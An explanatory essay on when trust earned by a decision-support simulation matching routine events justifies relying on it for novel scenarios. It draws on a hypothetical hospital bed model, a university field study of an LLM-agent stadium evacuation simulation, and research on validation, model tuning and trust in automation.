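# How trust in a decision-support simulation transfers from tested routine scenarios to novel ones

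## What a routine match is and what makes a scenario novel

A decision-support simulation is a computer model of a real system used to compare possible actions. Engineers use them to judge reactor and aircraft designs before building them, and governments use them to plan for floods, epidemics and climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works step by step through a mathematical model to approximate the modelled system's behaviour. Some simulations solve equations that govern the whole system. Others, called agent-based, give each simulated individual its own rules, and the overall pattern emerges from their interactions.

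People usually come to trust a simulation because its output matched events they could observe. These events are routine scenarios, meaning situations that recur, so people can check the output against what happened. But people most want the simulation for novel scenarios, for which no observations exist. Moser, Terejanu and colleagues (2012) point out in *Validating the Prediction of Unobserved Quantities* that predictions are normally made without such observations, since anyone who already had the data would not need the forecast. The difficulty is knowing when agreement in routine scenarios supports using the simulation in novel ones.

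Suppose a hospital group has 400 beds and a simulation of how they fill. Each day the program adds new admissions and subtracts discharges, which it sets at one sixth of the patients present because patients stay six days on average. When admissions are steady, occupancy settles at six times the daily admissions. The planners check the program against five ordinary winters, in which 40 to 60 patients arrived each day and filled 240 to 360 beds, and its count is within 5 percent of the real one. Then a pandemic threatens. The planners enter 100 admissions a day, the program predicts 600 occupied beds, and they must decide whether to build a field hospital with 200 beds.

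### What the five winters tested

Verification checks whether a simulation's code solves its equations correctly. The hospital's programmers could verify theirs by entering a constant 50 admissions a day and confirming that the count settles at 300, the figure they can calculate by hand. A program can pass that test and still not describe any real hospital. Validation compares a simulation's output with observations of the real system, for a stated use, as the comparison with the five winters does.

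Engineers disagree about what validation should cover. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, restrict it to measuring how accurate the output is. Moser and colleagues also include judging whether the model is good enough for its purpose. Under either definition, validation measures the error in particular outputs under certain conditions. The American National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) warns that a model may estimate one quantity well and another badly in the same problem. The hospital's program might predict average winter occupancy correctly but be wrong by 40 beds about occupancy on the worst day, which is the figure a planner cares about.

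The National Research Council therefore concludes that simply declaring a model "validated" is never justified. A proper statement specifies the quantity, the accuracy and the conditions. The hospital could say, for example, that its model predicts daily occupied beds to within 5 percent in winters with 40 to 60 admissions a day and free beds on the wards. This claim is much narrower than "the bed model works", and it does not cover the pandemic.

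A routine match is still useful where events repeat, because a record of hits and misses can be an excellent guide even for someone who doesn't know how the simulation works. The council's report compares two ways of forecasting the next day's highest temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Ninety percent of the actual temperatures fell within 14°F of a forecast that repeated the current day's high, and within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast, which draws on computer models. Anyone can use those figures to choose between the two forecasts, but only for days like the ones that produced them.

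### The tested range

The tested range, which engineers call the validation domain, is the set of conditions under which people have compared a simulation with observations. Using the simulation outside that range is extrapolation.

When admissions are the only input, the hospital's tested range is simply 40 to 60 a day. The range is harder to define with several inputs. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a discussion published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, engineering consultant William Oberkampf explains that a model is compared with data only at separate points, each with its own combination of conditions. The tested range is the region those points enclose. Accuracy varies within that region because the model's simplifying assumptions hold better in some places than in others. An engineer can estimate the error between tested points by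 fitting a curve to the errors found at those points.

The more inputs a model has, the less likely a new scenario is to fall inside the tested region. Suppose the new winter comes from the same distribution as the five old ones. For admissions alone, it has a two-in-three chance of falling between the lowest and highest values already seen, because any of the six winters is equally likely to have the highest value, and likewise the lowest. If the count also depends on patients' ages, staff sickness and the number of places in care homes, and these vary independently, the chance of falling inside on all four inputs is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 percent. With ten such inputs it is below 2 percent. Real inputs tend to move together, which raises these chances, but the National Research Council concludes that virtually every new problem in a space of many dimensions is an extrapolation. It adds that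 nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of the boundary outside very simple settings.

So the way in which a case is new matters more than the fact that it lies outside the tested range. If lying outside that range were disqualifying, the hospital could not use its program next January.

### Four kinds of novelty

**A point between tested conditions.** The planners have records of winters with 52 and 58 admissions a day and want a figure for 55. The program gives 330 beds, and they may reasonably expect an error of about the size they have seen before. This is the safest case, provided they have listed the right inputs. The National Research Council illustrates the problem with engineers who have timed the fall of a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from a tower 60 metres high and want to predict the fall of a softball. The softball's radius and density lie among those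 of the other three, but its surface differs in smoothness, which neither input records and which may alter the drag of the air. In the same way, a winter with 55 admissions a day could look ordinary from the bed program's inputs even if a new virus kept each patient in hospital twice as long.

**A larger magnitude under the same mechanism.** A mechanism is the process in the real system that produces the outcome of interest, here the ordinary flow of patients who arrive, receive treatment and go home. At 64 admissions a day, more than the hospital has ever recorded, the program gives 384 beds. The group still has beds free. If it hires enough nurses to keep the usual number per patient, patients have no obvious reason to stay longer than before.

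Moser and colleagues explain why such a step can be sound. Many models of physical systems combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable parts based on approximation or fitted data. They write the reliable theory as R(u, τ; r) = 0, where u is the state of the system, r describes the scenario, and τ is a quantity that the theory requires but does not supply. An embedded model approximates it as τ ≈ m(u; θ, s), where θ are adjustable parameters and s is the embedded model's own list of relevant conditions. Because r and s are different, an engineer can go far beyond the data in r while s stays within the range of the data.

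The bed program has this structure, although a hospital is not a physical system of the kind they discuss. Its reliable part is the bookkeeping. Tomorrow's patients equal today's patients plus arrivals minus departures, whether the hospital admits 64 people a day or 6,400. The weak part is the rule that a sixth of the patients leave each day, a fraction that presumably depends on how ill the patients are and how many nurses look after them. As long as illness and staffing stay within the range the five winters covered, the planners are extrapolating only the reliable part.

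A scenario can be novel because a quantity is so large that another mechanism takes over. At 100 admissions a day, the wards fill. Each nurse has more patients, and nurses begin to fall ill. Care homes refuse people who may be infectious, so patients who have recovered stay in the hospital. If the average stay rises to nine days, the hospital needs 900 beds, but the program still gives 600. Even after the field hospital opens, 300 patients have no bed. Doctors under pressure might instead send people home after five days, and then 500 beds would be enough. We can't tell from the winter records which would happen, because the hospital had spare beds in every one of those winters.

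The National Research Council says extrapolation is risky because new conditions may bring in phenomena that the model represents poorly, and the error then exceeds anything found in validation. It is also hard to predict when this will happen. NAFEMS observes that engineers do not yet have a single measure of how far from the tested points is too far, and the standards it describes call for extra uncertainty or new experiments once a calculation leaves the tested range. For the hospital, going from 64 to 68 admissions a day is as small a step as going from 60 to 64, but it raises the requirement from 384 beds to 408, which is more than the group owns.

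A scenario can also be novel because it involves an action nobody has yet taken, even if the conditions are ordinary. For example, planners might consider renting a hotel for patients who are nearly well, in a winter with 50 admissions a day. Every number they enter lies inside the tested range. But the figure of 50 reflects the habits of family doctors who know that the wards are crowded and hold some patients back. Once the doctors hear of the hotel, they may refer 58 patients a day, which would raise the requirement from 300 beds to 348. Data from past winters can't show how doctors would respond, because there was no hotel. Roy and Oberkampf list several sources of error that analysts find difficult to identify, including assumptions about how people operate or misuse a system, and cases where data exist for the parts but the prediction concerns the whole. The hotel plan involves some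 of both. Decision-support simulations are used to compare actions, so this kind of novelty will arise often, even in quiet years.

A scenario can be novel in several ways at once. For example, a field hospital in a pandemic is a new action, used at a magnitude where the old mechanism may already have failed.

### Predicted matches and tuned ones

The planners' confidence also depends on where the six days came from. If someone measured the length of stay from discharge records and the program then reproduced the bed counts, the match was a prediction that could have failed. If someone tried different values until the output fitted the bed counts, the six days were chosen to produce the match. Adjusting a model's parameters or parts until its output matches data is tuning, which engineers usually call calibration. Trucano, Swiler and colleagues (2006), in *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity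 analysis*, distinguish calibration, which maximises agreement with a set of data, from validation, which uses a comparison with data to measure how far to believe the code's predictions.

Tuning can hide two errors that cancel each other out in routine conditions. Suppose that patients really stay seven days, and that one in seven recorded admissions is a duplicate, created when a patient is transferred between hospitals in the group. In a week with 56 recorded admissions a day, there are 48 real ones, who fill 48 × 7 = 336 beds. The tuned program assumes a six-day stay and also gets 336, from 56 × 6. It will be right in every winter with the same share of transfers. In a pandemic, every hospital is full and transfers stop, so 100 recorded admissions a day are 100 real patients. They need 700 beds, but the program predicts 600.

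A better test holds some cases back. In the council's tower example, the engineers begin with a bowling ball and a simulation that includes only gravity. They pretend to know only that the strength of gravity is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. They use drops from 10 to 50 metres to narrow that range, predict the time for a drop from 60 metres, and only then compare it with a real one. The two agree well. The 60-metre drop is both a withheld test and a modest extrapolation. Even so, the council's report says that confidence in the prediction for 100 metres remains hard to quantify formally.

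The same simulation does poorly with the basketball and the baseball because it leaves out air resistance. Model discrepancy is the difference between a model and reality that remains after the best possible tuning. The National Research Council describes a correction for it that adds to each drop time an amount proportional to the height, with a larger amount for less dense balls. The corrected simulation fits the measurements much better. But it still leaves out the mechanism of air resistance, so it cannot produce the steady final speed that a ball reaches in a long fall, and its predictions become more suspect as the drop gets higher.

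Philosophers dispute how much more a predicted match should count than a tuned one. For the planners, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether a comparison could have exposed the fault they fear. A discriminating check is a comparison that a simulation wrong about the novel case would probably fail. Five winters with free beds do not provide such a check on what happens when beds run out, but one week in which a flood closed 150 beds, leaving 250 to serve a demand for 300, might.

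### Justified inference and actual trust

So far the question has been whether the planners are justified in relying on the figure of 600. Whether they actually rely on it is a separate question for psychology. A planner may distrust a sound extrapolation, or accept an unsound one because the program has been right for five years.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later research builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust. For example, people may trust a device but leave it off because they are too busy to turn it on. A study that records only what people did with a simulation therefore has not directly measured how much they trusted it.

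Calibrated trust matches how reliable the simulation is for the case at hand. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. Both cause harm. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. As an example of undertrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

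Two more terms from the same review apply closely to the hospital. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the program's reliability differs between 50 and 100 admissions a day, a planner who trusts it equally at both has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part or function. With high specificity, the planner could rely on the program's bookkeeping and doubt its discharge rule, which is roughly the division that follows from the four kinds of novelty.

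Trust transfer is the extension of trust earned on some cases to cases of another kind. It can be right or wrong, and a planner whose trust is calibrated in January can overtrust the same program in a pandemic without changing their opinion of it. For ordinary winters, anyone can compare the planner's confidence with the program's record, but there is no record for the pandemic until it has happened, and even then one outcome is weak evidence. If 600 beds turn out to be enough because longer stays and fewer admissions happened to cancel out, the planner was lucky, and the five winters still gave no good reason to expect that result.

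## A field study of a stadium evacuation simulation

The hospital planners are invented, but a group of university officials went through much the same steps with a real simulation. From May 2024 to August 2025, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of simulations with five officials who plan for emergencies at a university. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes how the officials rejected the first simulation, trained volunteers with a later one, judged that a rebuilt one matched an ordinary event, and then used it to think about severe weather and a bomb threat. The researchers knew of no earlier case in which policymakers had adopted such a system in their work.

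The simulations used language-model agents, simulated people whose decisions and messages come from a large language model. Older evacuation models give every simulated person fixed rules of movement. The officials knew about these older models but had never adopted them, because they doubted the models could capture the details of their situation. They were interested in language models because people in an emergency read announcements, misread them and pass on rumours.

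### Five versions in sixteen months

The officials worried most about communication, so the researchers began there. One hundred agents, each with the personality of a different student, received notices such as a lockdown order and posted their reactions on a simulated social network. One anxious agent saw a dormitory restriction as a violation of rights and posted an outraged response. Changing the wording of a notice changed which agents obeyed it.

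Three of the officials reviewed this version and set it aside because they had nothing to check it against. During a real emergency, much of the discussion happens in private Discord channels or among people overseas, which the team cannot see. One official warned that acting on such results could be dangerous when the risk was high, and suggested starting with something safer. They still thought misinformation was a pressing problem.

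The researchers then looked for an event that mattered to the team and could be observed. They chose commencement, the American graduation ceremony. It is the largest gathering on the campus, it happens every year, and anyone can watch the crowd leave.

In early April 2025 the researchers showed the team a simulation of 500 agents in an empty rectangle with an exit at each corner. The agents heard an evacuation announcement, exchanged messages with friends and chose a corner. The officials found the simulation too abstract. It had no aisles, bottlenecks, people with disabilities or volunteer coordinators directing the crowd, and it did not use the university's own announcement. One official asked whether the model could handle the real attendance of around 10,000.

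By the end of April, the researchers had a version with 3,000 agents in a copy of the stadium. Agents slowed down in dense crowds, wheelchair users had their own seats and exits, and coordinators stood at eight fixed points. The agents received the official message for severe weather, the emergency the team considered most likely. This time the officials' confidence rose sharply. One asked to see the whole evacuation and began to reason aloud about moving volunteers away from the exits and closer to the seats, where people decide which way to go. Another thought of using the simulation for training. Before the May ceremony, the officials added recordings of it to the coordinators' training sessions, although nobody had yet compared any version with a real event.

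The researchers attended the May 2025 commencement with the officials and recorded how the crowd left. No emergency occurred. More than half of the people present were family and friends of the students, and the 3,000-agent version had included none of them. After the ceremony many students went to look for their relatives, and the worst congestion formed around the family seating. The recordings used to train the volunteers had therefore left out most of the crowd and the cause of the worst congestion.

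The researchers rebuilt the model with nearly 13,000 agents, about 3,000 of them students and the rest family and friends, plus 50 coordinators. Relatives sat apart from the students, and each group exchanged messages to agree on where to go. In June, three officials compared this version with the recordings and their memories of the ceremony. They judged that it reproduced the ordinary exit, including where people gathered, the congestion near the track and the roughly 20 minutes it took. One said this "gives us some baseline trust, if you will".

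For the last version, the researchers kept the rebuilt model and varied the scenario. They simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, sent announcements with and without information about the location, and placed the coordinators in different positions. Moving the coordinators made little difference. The time it took 80 percent of the crowd to leave fell by 23.0 percent when the researchers opened another exit at the north-western corner. An official then proposed a temporary gate in the fence behind the stage. The researchers found that it worked less well in simulation than the north-western exit, and the team dropped the idea.

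By August 2025 the work had informed volunteer training, evacuation procedures and plans for changing the venue. The team's after-action report, the university's official record of what it learns from each event, described these outcomes and committed the team to continue using the simulation. Institutional obstacles prevented some ideas from being adopted, such as having local police take command during a bomb threat.

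### The trust bootstrap

Li and colleagues draw two lessons about trust from this history. The first, which they call the validation filter, is that the officials found a simulation useful only where they could compare its output with something they already knew. The second, the trust bootstrap, is that trust earned when a simulation matches a mundane event extends to scenarios that nobody can check. They recommend the trust bootstrap as a method, in which developers begin with routine scenarios that users recognise, confirm that the output matches what users expect, and only then introduce speculative cases.

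The university did not follow that order. The 500-agent and 3,000-agent versions both simulated an emergency, and the officials trained volunteers with the 3,000-agent version. One official was already thinking about a bomb threat when reviewing it. The comparison did not include the ordinary exit until June. So when the officials first used the simulation in practice, they trusted it because they recognised their stadium, their announcement and their coordinators.

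This may have been reasonable, since a recording that shows volunteers roughly what a moving crowd looks like can help them even if its numbers are wrong, and the officials waited until after the June comparison before exploring changes to the exits. But their approval in April also shows how much experts can miss. The officials had run the ceremony for years, yet Li and colleagues' list of what the officials found lacking in the 500-agent version does not mention families, an omission that became clear only through the real event.

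One case like this can establish that trust transfer happens in a working institution, and it can suggest what triggers it. It can't show whether the June match was the cause, because that would require a similar team that saw the emergency scenarios without seeing the match first. The record also consists of what the officials said and did in meetings with the simulation's builders, rather than measurements of trust. Only one of the three officials who rejected the first version was among the three who approved the later ones, so part of the apparent move from distrust to trust may be a difference between people.

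Li and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They studied a single domain, and their close relationship with the officials may have affected the outcome. The process took more time from both sides than many institutions could spare. They also did not test whether any of the changes makes people safer. Since real emergencies are rare, they suggest measuring outcomes that are easier to observe, such as whether volunteers trained with the simulation behave differently in drills.

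They also specify where the approach might work. The event should recur, so that people can observe it and agree on what is normal, and there should be a clear measure of success. Users should be able to turn their objections into definite changes to the model. In this project, the team adopted ideas most easily when the people interpreting the results could also change the procedure, as with training. It had more difficulty when other organisations had to agree.

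Much of the benefit that Li and colleagues describe does not depend on the simulation being right. One official saw all the agents moving smoothly at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities who might need an exit with a ramp. The faulty output brought out knowledge that interviews had not. Using a simulation this way requires very little trust. In the case of the gate behind the stage, however, the team discarded an option based on the simulated times, which requires a reason to believe those times, at least in comparison with each other.

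### What the June comparison tested

In the stadium simulation, a language model chooses each agent's destination and writes its messages, and a rule-based controller then moves the agent. The map is 2,400 by 1,200 units. An agent walks 24 units per round, or 16 if it has a mobility impairment. It keeps its full speed with fewer than four others nearby and slows steadily as that number rises towards 30, down to a minimum of 6.4 units per round for most agents. It slides along obstacles that block its path.

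The June comparison tested this controller fairly directly. If the aisles had been in the wrong place, or if crowding had slowed the agents far too little, the jams would have appeared in the wrong spots or the exit would have taken the wrong amount of time. These features should also carry over to an emergency, because the aisles are as wide during a bomb threat as they are after a ceremony, and people can't walk through one another in either case. In this respect the controller resembles the bookkeeping in the hospital's bed program, though it is slightly less certain to carry over because frightened people may walk faster or push.

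The finding about the extra exit depends mostly on this part. A planner can approximate it without a language model. If the exits limit the flow and people divide evenly among them, evacuation time is inversely proportional to the number of exits, so going from four to five cuts the time by 20 percent, compared with 23.0 percent in the simulation. The agreement is only rough, but it suggests that the figure comes largely from geometry.

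It also depends on people using the new exit. Whenever an agent makes a decision, the program gives it a list of the exits ranked by distance, with the direction of each, so every agent knows about every exit. A real spectator may not notice a gate that is normally shut.

Regrouping is harder to assess. The officials were pleased to see agents gather in the family areas on the east and west sides, as people had in May, and one said this was "because they're talking to each other". But the agents choose from twelve destinations that the researchers listed, including these family areas, so the simulation might have put people in the right places even if their conversations had added nothing. A run with the conversations switched off would help to show how much they contribute. Li and colleagues leave the comparison with conventional agent-based models to future work.

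The match also counts for less than a prediction made beforehand, because the researchers added families after the May ceremony showed that they were missing from the model, and the officials then judged the rebuilt model against the same ceremony. The next year's commencement would test the model on an event the researchers hadn't used to build it, provided that nobody adjusted the model in between.

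The comparison barely tested how the simulation models people's response to a threat. The rules for coordinators are the clearest example. When an agent comes within 50 units of a coordinator who recommends a different exit, its whole group has a 50 percent chance of stopping to reconsider. Agents near a coordinator also walk a third faster, to represent the urgency an authority figure creates. The researchers set these numbers, and an ordinary exit provides little evidence about them, because people strolling out after a ceremony have no strong reason to obey or ignore a volunteer.

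The finding that moving the coordinators had little effect depends on those numbers. Fifty circles with a radius of 50 units cover at most 14 percent of the map, wherever the coordinators stand. Real volunteers with megaphones might reach many more people, and then their positions could matter more. In April an official expected moving the volunteers nearer to the seats to help. The simulation gives a reason to doubt this, but that reason is only as good as the rule about influence, which nobody has checked.

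### Real emergencies and drills

Research on evacuations shows that people who hear an alarm usually do not leave at once. Engineers use the term "pre-evacuation time" for the interval between first becoming aware of an incident and deliberately starting to leave, and they regard estimating it as a key task for anyone who uses an evacuation model. An ordinary exit at the end of a ceremony has no comparable delay, since everyone knows it is time to go.

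The evacuation of the World Trade Center in 2001 is among the most closely studied cases. In its official investigation, NIST, the American standards agency, built causal models to explore why people did not start leaving immediately. Researchers also examined the role of looking for information and finishing tasks before leaving. For *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, public health scientists at Columbia University surveyed 1,444 people who had got out. An estimated 87 percent of the two towers' occupants left in under two hours, but evacuation times varied greatly, and the buildings' engineering did not fully explain the variation. The researchers traced the differences to factors such as what people saw and smelled, whether someone took the lead, how well organisations had prepared, and how crowded or smoky the route was.

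People in a stadium are closer to the exits than people in an office tower and can see much of what is happening, so the delay might well be shorter. But a five-minute delay would still add a quarter to a 20-minute exit, about as much as the extra exit saves. The simulation allows some delay, because agents in groups can keep discussing for another round before they choose a destination. The 128 students who attend alone don't have this option, since the program requires them to name a destination straight away. The length of the delay in the simulation therefore depends on what the language model writes and how many seconds a round represents, and the June comparison could not show whether either is right for a bomb threat.

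Evacuation researchers have also found that people tend to leave by a route they know, often the way they came in, even when another exit is nearer. This habit does little harm in a routine departure, when many people are heading for a particular car park or restaurant anyway. In an emergency it can leave some exits crowded and others nearly empty. The north-western exit may be underused for this reason, because few people in the crowd would ever have used it. If a tenth of the crowd chose it instead of a fifth, and the rest divided evenly among the other four exits, each of those would carry 22.5 percent of the people, compared with 25 percent without the north-western exit. By the same rough reasoning as before, the saving would fall from 20 percent to 10.

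Panic, on the other hand, is less of a problem for the simulation than one might expect. Gwynne (2016), an evacuation researcher writing for firefighters, reports that life-safety specialists now widely accept a more nuanced account than the old assumption that fire would make a crowd bolt for the exits or freeze. In this account, evacuees build up a picture of the incident from the risk they perceive, the information they have and the people around them, and their response is complex but not necessarily chaotic. If so, Li and colleagues were right to simulate groups who talk before they move. The students' search for their families may also carry over to an emergency, and might become stronger. However, Li and colleagues note that they could not observe people under an active threat, when fear, uncertainty and questions of authority may change how a crowd coordinates.

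Little data is available to fill this gap. Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, in *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, collected pre-evacuation times for 13,591 people in 16 countries, from 103 drills and only 9 real fires. They describe such data as typically scarce, partial and hard to obtain. Drills are closer to an emergency than the end of a ceremony is, because people have to interpret an alarm and decide to stop what they are doing. But participants often know or suspect that there is no danger. Gwynne, Boyce and colleagues (2016), in *Pros and Cons of Egress Drills*, add that organisations use and interpret drill results inconsistently, and so get less out of the drills than they could.

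### Matching the group without matching the people

The officials compared crowd behaviour, but the emergency scenarios depend more on how individuals react to an announcement. Research published in 2026 shows that language-model agents can match people's behaviour as a crowd without matching their individual reactions.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine openly available language models with the records of a large experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player was placed in a network and chose one move per round to play against all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a player who betrayed a cooperator earned 10 and left the other with nothing, and two betrayers earned nothing. Betraying therefore never earned a player less than cooperating,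 whatever the other player did. The researchers gave language-model agents the same networks and payoffs, but called the moves "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

The nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with the one whose overall curve was closest to the human data, a version of Meta's Llama 4. In its simulated groups, as in the human ones, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then settled at similar levels in a regular grid and an irregular network. Some of this agreement exists because the researchers chose the model for its overall curve.

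Individual agents behaved differently from individual people. In the regular grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The agents averaged 29 percent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points, and far fewer of them habitually cooperated or habitually betrayed. The researchers also measured how a player's chance of cooperating changed with the number of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. Among players in the grid who had just betrayed their neighbours, this relationship sloped in opposite directions for agents and people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some of the measures closer to the human data, but the agents' rules for responding to their neighbours still did not match those of people.

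Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that agreement at group level may be enough to forecast a group outcome under conditions close to those already observed. It is not enough to predict how people will respond to a new incentive or intervention. The officials wanted both kinds of prediction from the stadium simulation.

A group-level match of this sort could come from the stadium's exit capacity alone. Suppose that the four exits together let through 650 people a minute. As long as every exit has a queue, a crowd of 13,000 needs 20 minutes to leave, whether people choose their exits by talking it over with their families or by copying the person in front. The simulated total time would look right even if the agents' reasons were entirely wrong. In an emergency the reasons do matter, because they determine who hesitates, who turns back for a relative and who believes the announcement.

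Kim and Boggust (2026) argue in *What People Almost Did* that behaviour does not reveal the reasoning behind it. In one of their examples, a pregnant woman misses an automated health call. She may share her phone with her household, or she may distrust the caller, and a health service would need a different remedy in each case. A simulation that correctly predicts the missed call could still lead the service to the wrong remedy. In the stadium, a family that stays near its seats after the ceremony may be taking photographs. During a bomb threat, a family in the same place may be waiting for a student it can't find, and a more urgent announcement might not move it.

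Kim and Boggust propose comparing the reasons agents give with the reasons people in the same situation report. This is possible in principle with language-model agents, which can write out what they considered before acting. But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer, and people's accounts of their own motives are imperfect too. Kim and Boggust consider the measurement an open problem.

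### Believability as a test

The stadium officials at least had a real event to compare with the simulation. Much of the research on language-model agents has relied on weaker evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 papers in which interacting agents were supposed to represent human behaviour. In 22 of them, the main evidence was subjective. Either someone judged that the agents seemed human, or the researchers argued that the results resembled a familiar social pattern. Fifteen papers offered no other evidence. The judges were often the researchers themselves, and sometimes experts, paid online workers or another language model.

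People without training are poor at recognising AI-written text, so they approve it easily. Larooij and Törnberg also point out that a researcher can make a good result more likely by showing judges the simulated material without the real material beside it. Where researchers compared the two numerically, they often found large differences, with agents writing longer and more polite text than people do. Even careful comparisons sometimes examined the wrong feature. For example, researchers studying how a social media platform's algorithm affects its users tested whether the simulated posts read like real ones, when they needed to test whether the agents reacted to each other's posts as users do.

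Most of the 35 papers also relied on a single simulation run, although language-model agents behave differently each time. Repeating the runs would not be enough, since *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, 2026) found that minor changes to the instructions could shift cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points.

The June comparison at the stadium was better than most because the officials judging it knew the event well and had recordings to compare with the simulation. But their experience covered only ordinary departures. When they looked at a simulated bomb threat, they had no recording to compare it with and could say only whether it seemed plausible. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that plausibility is least dependable when people use a simulation to compare interventions,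 because small setup choices, such as how the instructions describe a person or the order in which agents interact, can decide which option looks best.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) explain in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* why a planner would need more than a believable simulation, which shows only that its agents can generate a certain pattern. Someone who uses it to ask what would happen under conditions nobody has observed is also claiming that particular parts of the simulation cause the outcome and correspond to real processes. They ask modellers to state this correspondence explicitly and then provide evidence that could have proved it wrong.

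The stadium results meet this demand to different degrees. The result for the extra exit depends mostly on the layout and the walking speeds, which have both been tested to some extent against a real crowd. The result for the coordinators depends on the rule that half of the groups reconsider when a volunteer points them elsewhere. A drill could test that rule. Volunteers could send part of a crowd towards an unfamiliar exit while observers counted how many groups changed direction. If one group in ten did so, or nine in ten, the university would have to rerun its comparison of coordinator positions.

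## When agreement on ordinary cases supports conclusions about extreme ones

The stadium officials reasoned from an ordinary exit to a bomb threat, and the hospital planners are tempted to reason from five winters to a pandemic. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. In routine scenarios, the simulation's output matched what people observed.
2. The mechanisms that produced the routine outcomes will also produce the novel one.
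3. The simulation represents those mechanisms accurately enough, all the way from the routine scenarios to the novel one.
4. Therefore the simulation's output for the novel scenario will be accurate enough to act on.

People tend to state the match and the conclusion but skip the steps between them. The five winters support the first step, but the hospital had free beds throughout, so a planner who wants to rely on the figure of 600 needs another reason to accept the second.

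A closer match with the data would not show that the model is right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, point out that inferring a model is right because its output matches the data, as a right model's would, commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, someone promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend finds the writer at home and concludes that it is raining, but the writer may have stayed in on a sunny day because the paper was important. A mismatch does show that something in the model is wrong, but a match shows only that the model could still be right. Many varied matches make it more probable that the model's basic picture is sound.

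*When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (2026) formalizes this gap for AI systems that approximate solutions to partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of air and heat. Developers use a score, q(A; R, K), to measure how well a system's output A agrees with reference results R and obeys tested constraints K. A scientist using the output has to make a different judgement, W(A; O, C, H, E), about whether A and the record of its checks are enough evidence for a claim C about a real object O, under assumptions H and a standard of evidence E. Because the score doesn't depend on the claim, the object or the assumptions, in general it cannot determine W without a further argument specific to the claim. In the hospital example, the score is the 5 percent error, and H includes the assumption that patients will keep staying six days.

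### Facts that license the step

The philosopher John Norton argues that facts about the subject, rather than any general rule of logic, justify every induction. In an example from 2003, a chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can safely conclude that all bismuth does. A few samples of wax that melt at 91°C don't justify the same conclusion about all wax. The two arguments have the same form, but samples of a chemical element are generally alike in such properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

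Even a conclusion about cases between tested points depends on a fact of this kind. In *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy*, Mättig (2021) compares the law of falling bodies, where a few measurements are enough to trust the heights in between, with London's Millennium Bridge, which had to close after unforeseen resonances appeared. Falling bodies behave smoothly from one height to the next, but bridges can respond violently to one particular rhythm. For the bed program, the relevant fact is that a patient's length of stay does not depend on how many other patients there are, which is roughly true while the wards have room.

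In 1992, James Hodges and James Dewar, analysts at the American research institute RAND, listed four requirements a situation must meet before anyone can validate a model of it. People must be able to observe and measure it, its causal structure must stay constant over time, that structure must also stay constant when conditions the model leaves out vary, and there must be ample data for testing predictions. An ordinary winter in the hospital meets all four. In a pandemic, the causal structure changes, and the policies of care homes, which the program leaves out, begin to matter.

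In *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2020, first published in 2012) apply the list to the models that governments use to plan energy systems decades ahead. Checking a 30-year projection takes 30 years, by which time it is useless for planning. Meanwhile, technology and national priorities change the structure of the economy, and geopolitical events that no model includes can change the outcome. DeCarolis and colleagues conclude that these models fail the first three conditions. They add that analysts who have compared old projections with what happened have generally found little skill.

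The list is more useful as a set of questions about what will stay constant than as a strict test, which would rule out every novel scenario because nobody has observed one. Before running the simulation, planners can ask whether the structure they tested will hold and whether something they left out will start to vary.

Oreskes and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can validate a model of any natural system, even for ordinary conditions, because things outside the model can always affect the system. In a groundwater model, for example, hydrologists know the properties of the rock only at a few places, the equations average over what happens in individual pores, and the measurements rest on assumptions. They wrote when American agencies were preparing to use such models to judge a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy had defined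 validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues thought the department was promising the public something that no comparison between a model and observations could establish. They proposed the word "confirmation" instead, because confirmation comes in degrees.

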